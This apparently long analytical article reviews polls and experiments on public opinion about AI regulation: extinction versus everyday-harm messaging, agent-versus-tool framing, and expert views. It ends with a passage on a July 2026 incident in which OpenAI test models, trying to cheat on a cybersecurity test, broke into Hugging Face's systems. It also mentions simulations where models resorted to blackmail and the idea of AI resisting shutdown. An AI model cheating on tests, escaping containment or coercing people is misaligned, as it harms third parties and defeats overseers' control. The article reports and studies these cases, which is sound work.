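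Party differences support this reading. Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) were almost equally likely to say that companies should demonstrate control first. When CBS News asked three months later whether companies should slow down or stop, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said yes. So some Republicans must support the condition without wanting anyone to slow down now, perhaps because they think AI smarter than humans is a long way off or that companies will meet the condition in time.

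When voters in the same poll had to choose between policies, only 21% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory standards. So at least 61% of voters agreed that companies should wait until they can demonstrate control but did not choose the ban. These answers can be consistent, because the ban also covered AI that isn't smarter than humans, and the standards included measures to stop AI from evading human control. Many voters may have thought that the standards met the condition that companies demonstrate control.

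Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. But slower AI development may not seem like much of a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast. In a Rutgers University poll that set the risks of AI against innovation, a smaller majority of 59% favored strict regulation and 25% favored minimal regulation.

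Two poll questions that mention China show how much support for caution depends on what people would have to give up. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was riskier, limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation seemed riskier to 43% and strict regulation to 33%, while 23% were not sure. Being careful requires no particular sacrifice, but people can dislike strict government regulation for its own sake.

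The questions about waiting do measure whether people think the builder of a powerful system should have to show that it is controllable, rather than somebody else having to show that it is dangerous. Lawmakers could write that principle into law, and the AI Policy Institute polled voters on something close to it. 65% preferred requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release, and 22% preferred leaving this voluntary. Democrats (70%) were only 8 points more likely than Republicans (62%) to want compulsory review.

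This question is a better guide to support for a law because it specifies who must act and when, and gives opponents a respectable alternative. It leaves open what would happen to a model that failed the review. Respondents can also favor compulsory review without having much faith in the reviewers. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities of every age group doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use.

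## Message tests: extinction warnings against everyday harms

Campaigners who want a law on advanced AI have to choose between warning that AI might kill everyone and talking about everyday harms, such as lost jobs and children who grow attached to chatbots. Researchers have tested both kinds of message, but they have measured different outcomes, such as whether people believe the danger is real, support a policy, or do something like sign a petition. A message that succeeds on one of these outcomes may fail on another. In the 63-country climate experiment, for example, the gloomy text made people share more information online but do less of the task that paid for tree planting.

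### Eighteen messages on six themes

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested eighteen short messages on 1,063 Americans. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, so its staff were looking for messages that would build a movement.

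They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the best and the worst at making them want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. A score of zero means people picked a message as best and worst about equally often.

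Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored well, whichever of the three messages people saw. Messages about weapons scored modestly, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

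These scores are relative. Each reader has to name a worst message fifteen times, even if all eighteen would lead them to sign a petition or none would. The test is good evidence that messages about jobs work better than messages about extinction, but it can't show whether a warning about extinction is better than no message.

An average may also be the wrong guide for a campaign, which needs only a committed minority. If 3% of people would write to their representative about extinction and nobody would write about jobs, extinction could still come last in this test. Job messages may score well without leading to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

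Each theme had only three messages, so one low-scoring message could also pull down its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged about zero.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though both concern catastrophes AI could cause. This complicates the conclusion that catastrophe doesn't motivate people. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world events raised the weapons messages' scores. Even so, a familiar kind of catastrophe seems to have moved people more than an unfamiliar one.

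### Three explanations that the test did not test

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fall flat:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying. A warning that AI will improve itself faster and faster therefore sounds unrealistic.
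- People engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. The message test recorded which messages people preferred but not why.

Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence counts against the idea that people avoid thoughts of death. When focus groups talked about children, they kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" rose far above searches for "AI extinction". *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, also influenced opinion and policy despite its deadly subject. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second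 World War. That is reasonable, but it relies on the explanation about personal experience and leaves little for the fear of death to explain.

The explanation about exponential growth has a similar problem, because forecasts of mass unemployment also depend on AI improving quickly, yet messages about jobs did best.

Personal experience fits the results better, but so does the simpler explanation that people think extinction is unlikely. An experiment could separate the two by making a danger feel closer without giving evidence that it will happen. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes such a design for science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing, with an AI system, a personal account of waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Another read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and a third did a writing task with no policy content. The personal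 accounts made the distant policy risk feel close. This would be harder to do for an AI takeover, because most people have waited for a doctor but have not experienced anything like a takeover.

### A problem that makes other problems worse

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health among the problems that mattered most to them. Political scientists call this relative importance salience. Trippenbach and colleagues care about salience because political insiders and lobbyists largely decide issues that the public ranks low.

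The same people were much more worried when asked about particular effects of AI. According to the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), 60% were concerned that AI would replace human relationships and 57% that it would cause mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules three to one.

Trippenbach and colleagues also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% across various polls, including this one. So when people can name every worry they have, they express about as much concern about loss of control as about jobs. The difference appears when they have to choose between messages, as in the October test.

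The foundation's focus groups suggest one reason why messages about everyday harms do better. Participants described AI as something that happens to them, and some of the most politically active described it as part of a wider loss of control. They mostly meant personal control, over their work and families. A message about a child's chatbot addresses that feeling directly, while a message about superintelligence is about technical control, which few people have any experience of.

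AI has since risen up the list. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked it only 29th of 39 issues for American voters early that year, but no other issue had gained as much importance. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Asking about the next five years probably favours AI over problems people already have.

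A Swedish follow-up by Futurion (2026) and the Seismic Foundation found the same pattern. Swedes saw war, terrorism and crime as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make them worse. They were most pessimistic about its effects on disinformation and unemployment.

### How far an argument moves a probability

People may be open to persuasion about a risk even if they rarely think about it. Two studies measured belief by asking people to estimate the probability of catastrophe before and after they saw the arguments.

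In 2024, two writers on AI risk ran an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the largest round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

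Small changes in the design had large effects. In the first round, which paired each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. People gave lower estimates when they pressed buttons for ranges such as "1–5%" than when they typed a number or used a slider. With the slider, they also changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

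One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Some of them were evidently judging how well the text supported its own claim, rather than whether it gave them a reason to fear extinction. Researchers who ask only how convincing a warning is could be badly misled.

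The appeal to expert opinion did worst. It seems to have implied that experts put the risk at around 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so it made sense to lower the estimate.

The Harvard book talk of March 2026 produced a larger change, in an audience that had chosen to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 people, out of about 180, who answered surveys before and after the event. They heard a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments, and audience questions. The median risk estimate rose 20 points, but this exaggerates the effect because people answered in bands, most of them 15 or 20 points wide. The mean rose only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same band.

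People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 60% in the top row represents nine people, and the 20% in the bottom row represents two. Some may also have felt they should give a higher number after an hour on the subject. Nate Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the book it promoted, is also one of the study's two authors.

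The audience was unusual in that, before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked the same question in 2023. Agreement had little room to rise, and it reached 96% after the talk. The event is therefore better evidence that an hour of discussion can change the views of interested newcomers than that it would change the views of the public.

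### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics accept that warnings of extinction change beliefs and object to them for that reason. They argue that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and that this benefits technology companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content rather than style.

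The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, concern about present harms should have fallen. These are the changes, compared with the control group:

| Belief about AI's present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
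| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 change suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger experiment a few weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. After they corrected for testing so many, only the +0.18 change in the table remained significant, and it is in the opposite direction. Reading about catastrophe may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

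This is strong evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from everyday harms, at least just after they read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between problems, while a survey respondent can worry about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects which risks governments fund and regulators watch.

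People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but they rated the impact of both about the same. This is surprising if catastrophe means human extinction. Germans similarly gave the destruction of humanity a lower risk score than the destruction of jobs, so answers about severity may partly reflect how seriously people take the possibility of an outcome.

### When beliefs change more than policy preferences

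In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured belief and support for regulation in the same people. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI saving energy, a negative text about its electricity use and emissions, or nothing. The table shows the change in points compared with people who read nothing. The first two rows use scales from −100 to +100.

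| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Both texts changed beliefs about five times as much as they changed support for regulation. The positive text increased support for subsidies much more, probably because it was about energy efficiency in buildings, which the subsidies would fund. A message seems to increase support for a policy most when the policy follows directly from it.

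The paper's abstract reports that reassurance lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. The −4.2 effect has a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 limit. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the text had no effect. Brodeur and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but the more common two-sided tests would double the p-values to 0.14 for the positive text and 0.054 for the negative one, both above the limit.

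If the effect is real, it fits the prediction that people who feel reassured see less need for rules. But the text reassured readers about energy and didn't mention whether anyone can control AI.

Other studies compare only everyday harms. For a doctoral dissertation on AI rules in the EU and the US, 1,310 people each read about either disinformation, job loss or children's safety online. Political affiliation and concern for the environment strongly predicted support for regulation. A short message can hardly change these traits, which may be another reason why policy views move less than beliefs.

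Studies usually find much larger effects when they ask people whether a text changed their mind. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave people educational material on catastrophic risks, which they read for three minutes on average. Afterwards, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. In the 2024 poll, which compared people's estimates before and after, most hadn't changed theirs.

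### Adding a remedy to the warning

Kim Witte's work on health messages suggests that a frightening warning works best when it comes with a remedy people believe in. A master's student at Oxford tested a similar idea on 1,200 Americans. Three groups read articles explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors use it or because it escapes control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was the control group.

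The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, though the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. These readers were more convinced that regulation would work and found their article more credible.

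This fits the idea that support for a law depends on how much danger people see, multiplied by the share of it they think the law would remove. Readers of the hope article saw less danger than readers of the fear article but had more confidence that regulation would reduce it, and they supported an agency at least as much. When the student asked about a six-month pause in AI development, support was highest among readers of the fear article. Good news about efforts to reduce the risk gives people a reason to trust a regulator, but it also gives them a reason to oppose a pause.

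The student's experiment used only one article of each kind, so the articles' tone or choice of facts could explain the differences. It also did not randomly vary people's faith in regulation. A cleaner test would give everyone the same warning and tell a randomly chosen half about a law that could prevent the catastrophe.

*How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* measured support for socially beneficial AI research, not for regulation. Telling people that scientists agree increased that support. The message worked more through hope among people who believed that scientists can work together effectively, and more through factual beliefs among those who didn't.

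Blue Rose Research tested how much each of more than a thousand political videos raised support for the Democrats, and those offering bold solutions to AI's effects were among the most effective. One predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed new job, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home. The firm published its results by topic, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the promises and how much from the threat. The promises all concern life after AI has taken the jobs, so a voter could back them while assuming that nobody will control the technology itself.

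### From preference to action

The evidence is thinnest on whether messages lead people to act. The Seismic Foundation's test measured which message people thought would make them act. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article's main results cover only beliefs. Another team tested political messages about AI and jobs on 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. They looked at signatures on real Change.org petitions and found considerable potential to mobilise people. Signatures are a closer measure of political action, though signing a petition online takes only a few seconds.

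Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading researchers and company heads signed a statement on the subject, but were low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news of Adam Raine's death spread. Interest followed a concrete story, though people may have been looking up the news rather than wanting a law. Google also scales its figures to the busiest moment on the chart, so a huge peak for one term makes the others look close to zero.

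The researchers' strategy depends on what happens after people have mobilised. They argue that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became environmental policy. They admit that a campaign could stall at parental controls or an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing to stop an uncontrollable AI.

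The message test named no laws, so it can't show which outcome is likelier. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some encouragement for the strategy. Its focus groups backed six safety policies, including a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If a bill included a kill switch, a voter who came to the issue because of her son's chatbot could support that measure as readily as one who fears extinction.

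## Describing AI as an agent or as a tool

Campaigners have to decide which of AI's harms to describe and how to describe AI itself. An article might describe a chatbot deciding to reject a customer's refund request, or a shop using a chatbot to reject it. The first description treats AI as an agent that has aims and makes choices, and the second treats it as a tool that somebody uses.

Describing AI as an agent or as a tool could affect what readers want the law to do. A company makes a tool and people use it, so a law can require the company to test its product, and a court can punish a user who commits fraud with it. An agent may seem solely responsible for its choices, but a court cannot fine or imprison a chatbot. Readers may therefore find an agent more dangerous but also harder to govern, so their support for a law could go up or down.

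Describing AI as a tool could also weaken support for regulating AI companies, if readers blame only the person who misused the product. Describing it as an agent could strengthen support for a ban on building it, since a ban would remove the need to control it.

Critics of human-like, or anthropomorphic, language worry instead that it makes people overestimate AI. For example, "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, suggests that the chatbot perceives things. All these arguments depend on the assumption that wording affects readers' beliefs.

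### Changing the words but not the facts

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested that assumption. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online who had no background in computer science or AI. Each person answered a survey before and after reading excerpts from three published articles. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained.

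Two packets were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two were about recommendation systems, which companies such as Netflix use to suggest films. Each subject had a human-like version and a plain version with the same facts. The versions differed in whether they used verbs that suggest human abilities, and in whether they described the AI as doing something or people as using it to do something.

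| Subject | Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommendation systems | "smart engines which make predictions" | "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions" |

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including a *New York Times* article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers used this group to check that a single reading session could change people's answers at all.

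The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 for "no difference" means the results were seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had the kind of effect they thought plausible. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive and those above 10 as strong evidence.

| Question group | Human-like against plain wording, both subjects combined | Before and after the catastrophe articles |
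|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for harm | No difference (6.4 to 7.3) | No change for users (4.8) or developers (3.3), inconclusive for the AI itself |
| Loss of human control | No difference (7.1) | Inconclusive |
| Replacement of human workers | No difference overall (9.2) | No change overall (7.0) |
| Whether safety testing works | No difference (8.0) | Less confidence in testing (37) |
| AI's overall effect on society | No difference (8.2) | More negative (about 147,000) |

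Human-like wording made no detectable difference in any of the five groups. The result was inconclusive for the question of whether AI will match human teachers, one of the separate questions about workers. The catastrophe articles changed some beliefs, so the participants were able to change their minds.

The evidence against small effects is weaker. On the five-point questions, the researchers compared "no difference" with effects of typically up to about half a point. When they tested for effects half that size, the Bayes factor for language models and loss of control fell from 1.9 to 1.1, which is no evidence either way. The task also took 38 minutes on average, while people may spend years reading about AI that "thinks" and "decides".

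### Loss of control and responsibility in the experiment

The questions on loss of control changed between the two surveys. In the first, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while in the second they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to agree with, so the useful comparison is between packets. Higher scores mean more worry.

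| Packet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Catastrophe articles | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Human-like wording went with slightly more worry about language models and slightly less about recommendation systems, and these differences nearly cancel out. The type of AI mattered much more than the wording. With either wording, people who read about language models ended up about 0.4 points more worried than people who read about film and shopping suggestions.

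Readers of the catastrophe articles ended up the most worried, about 0.6 points above the recommendation groups and 0.2 above the language-model groups. The reported result for these articles is inconclusive because Hou and colleagues compared the same readers before and after reading, and the switch to harder statements hides any increase. The articles probably made people more worried about losing control, although chance may explain part of the 0.2-point gap.

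Participants read short scenarios and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3). In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong information about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. Before reading, all five groups ranked users as most responsible on average (1.7 to 1.9), followed by developers (about 2.0) and the AI (2.2 to 2.3). Users came first partly because they deliberately spread lies in some scenarios.

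The plain packet on recommendation systems repeatedly described companies as using the technology, which should have helped readers see who was responsible. But its readers did not rank developers as clearly more responsible than readers of the human-like version did. Changing a few verbs or making "companies" the subject of a sentence seems too weak to change whom people blame.

### What happens to blame when the AI really acts alone

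Descriptions that change what the AI does have a much larger effect. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave three groups of about 50 British and American adults a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The versions differed in who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the method. Participants rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

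| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Participants treated the AI much like a tool when it followed orders and like an agent when it chose its own method. Giving it its own goal as well made almost no difference. Another version of the story included the system's developer, whom participants judged highly responsible for causing the harm. Including the developer lowered the user's share of responsibility but not the AI's.

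Blaming the AI becomes a practical problem in court because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

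The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it over everyone roughly in proportion. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and lowered the company to 30%. Under the common rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would get $90,000 from the first juror's division and $75,000 from the third's.

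In 73% of the 97 judgements that blamed the AI, jurors moved at least some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. The figure was 27% without jurors who only spread the share in proportion. People who thought of everyday AI as having a mind were hardly more likely to blame the system, with correlations of about 0.1 that may be due to chance. This fits the finding that human-like wording did not change who people held responsible.

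A law can settle who is responsible for harm caused by AI by stating who must pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the EU will hold producers strictly liable for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims will not have to prove carelessness. No US jurisdiction has such a rule for AI.

### Autonomy, fear and bans

None of these three studies asked about support for regulation. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It described an imaginary assistant called Corion to US adults. Some read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and change its own goals, and others read that it could do neither. The descriptions strongly affected how autonomous people thought Corion was. In the first experiment, people who read that it had these abilities rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100, and the others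 rated it at 12.

In all three experiments that varied autonomy, with 2,446 people in total, those who read about the autonomous Corion thought AI in general was slightly more likely to harm people. They were not significantly more supportive of banning advanced kinds of AI in any of the three. We would expect this if an agent seems more dangerous but no easier to govern. But the researchers did not measure whether people thought a law could work, so they can't show that this is the reason.

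The experiments were also too small to rule out a modest effect on support. In the largest, with 1,451 people, the autonomous description raised perceived harm by about 0.1 standard deviations. Perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.58, so if the increase in perceived harm raised support at that rate, support would have risen by about 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment could easily have missed an increase that small, because the standard error of the estimated effect on support was about 0.05.

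The bans were also an odd choice for testing beliefs about control. One was a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, and another concerned AI that can feel. Someone alarmed by Corion's independence might want safety tests or a compulsory off switch but see no reason for either ban. No experiment discussed here has described AI to people as an agent or as a tool and then asked whether they would support laws on testing, audits or liability.

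### Two groups of AI experts

Experts disagree about whether AI is more like a tool or an agent, and about whether people can control it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. In the first view, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can simply turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

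People closer to the tool view wanted companies to build highly capable AI sooner and knew less about safety research. People closer to the agent view were more likely to work on safety and gave it higher priority. Field found the groups from correlations between answers, so the survey does not show how many experts belong to each. The averages by profession give some idea of the gap, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

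| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

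The professions disagreed sharply about the danger, but few people in any of them thought safety work was a waste of time, and industry staff were the least likely to think so. An engineer who expects to be able to switch off any AI can still value research that stops it from making mistakes.

Many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas of safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. An AI whose only goal is to book flights can't book them if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off. According to the paper's abstract, 21% of the experts had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

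Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing about AI safety research. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety in the first place. Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking that AI risks are overstated (−0.23). When Field gave the experts short texts, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, their views hardly changed.

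Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied. There were at most ten safety researchers, largely from a fellowship he took part in, so their averages are rough.

### Which danger the public fears more

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Even after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, 52% said people using AI and 33% said AI agents. 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Germans had earlier given misuse by criminals a higher risk score than losing control of AI.

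The question measures which danger worries people more, so it is only a rough guide to whether they see AI as a tool or an agent. Someone who thinks AI will soon have goals of its own may still fear terrorists more. How people see AI may also depend on what it is doing. Rutgers University found that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them.

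Quinnipiac's published totals don't show how each group felt about regulation, but they imply that most people in both groups supported independent safety standards. In the same poll, 86% supported the standards, so 14% opposed them or were unsure. People who feared AI agents more made up 33% of respondents. Even if that group included the entire 14%, the remaining 19 points, or 58% of the group, would still support the standards. By the same reasoning, at least 73% of those who feared misuse more would support them.

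## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and opinion after it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The immediate damage was limited, but many people called it the first real case of a developer losing control of its AI. Researchers had mostly asked people to imagine such an event, and they could now see whether a real one changed people's minds.

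Research on older hazards suggests that the incident should have affected public opinion. The Three Mile Island accident alarmed people mainly because it suggested that nobody had the technology under control, and people have a similar reason to worry when an AI company finds its own models inside someone else's computers.

### The incident and the dispute over it

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack, which it reported to the police. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible and had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider the incident the first real-world loss of control, and that many have called it a "warning shot".

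OpenAI's staff later described the incident as a turning point. At the Black Hat security conference in August, the engineer Michael Dalton said it meant that fully automated attacks by AI "are real now". He said it showed that the models were very capable, but stressed that their permissions and the systems they could reach limited what they could do.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the early accounts were exaggerated. He says that OpenAI had not restricted the models properly, and that they followed a logical route to an outside server rather than going rogue. In his view, journalists and safety researchers repeated a story that suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful. He also notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to base its investigation on a narrow timeline supplied by OpenAI. METR's report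 of 26 August did not assess the safeguards or the full extent of the breach.

Higgins is most convincing when he disputes the wilder claims. One widely shared blog post described the models as founding "civilizations", and a member of Congress wrote that they had chosen a leader and used kamikaze agents. He is less convincing when he rejects the word "hacking", since Hugging Face thought the intrusion was serious enough to call the police. He thinks that OpenAI either permitted the access or built its guardrails badly. Bad guardrails would still be a failure of technical control, because OpenAI would have failed to keep its models where it wanted them. People can still disagree about whether this happened because the models were too clever to contain or because the company was careless.

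### What one accident can tell people about control

This dispute affects how much a reasonable person should learn from the incident. In an example with invented numbers, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies can contain their models. She expects a public escape in 5% of years if they can and in 50% of years if they can't. After hearing about one escape, she should put the probability that they can't at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

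Her brother agrees with Higgins. He thinks a careless company will have accidents whether or not its models could be contained with proper care, so he expects an escape in 40% of years if they could be contained and in 50% if they couldn't. The same news raises his belief that they couldn't be contained only from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. He may still want a law, since safety rules can correct carelessness.

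Experts disagreed along similar lines. An OpenAI employee told Booth that patching everything a creative AI can do is impossible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited nuclear plants, replied in effect that OpenAI had not tried hard enough. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and she said OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed. Voters who agree with Khlaaf have a good reason to want strict standards, while those who agree with the employee might want a ban or might give up.

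The incident was also evidence about whether AI can be governed. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose safety incidents, but only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No law required OpenAI to disclose this one. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but the governor signed a weaker one. Some people might conclude that AI laws are useless, and others that a slightly different law would have worked.

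The public can react only to incidents it hears about, so voluntary disclosure also makes a year with few reported incidents less reassuring. The OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic had disclosed an incident of its own in April.

### The same questions before and after

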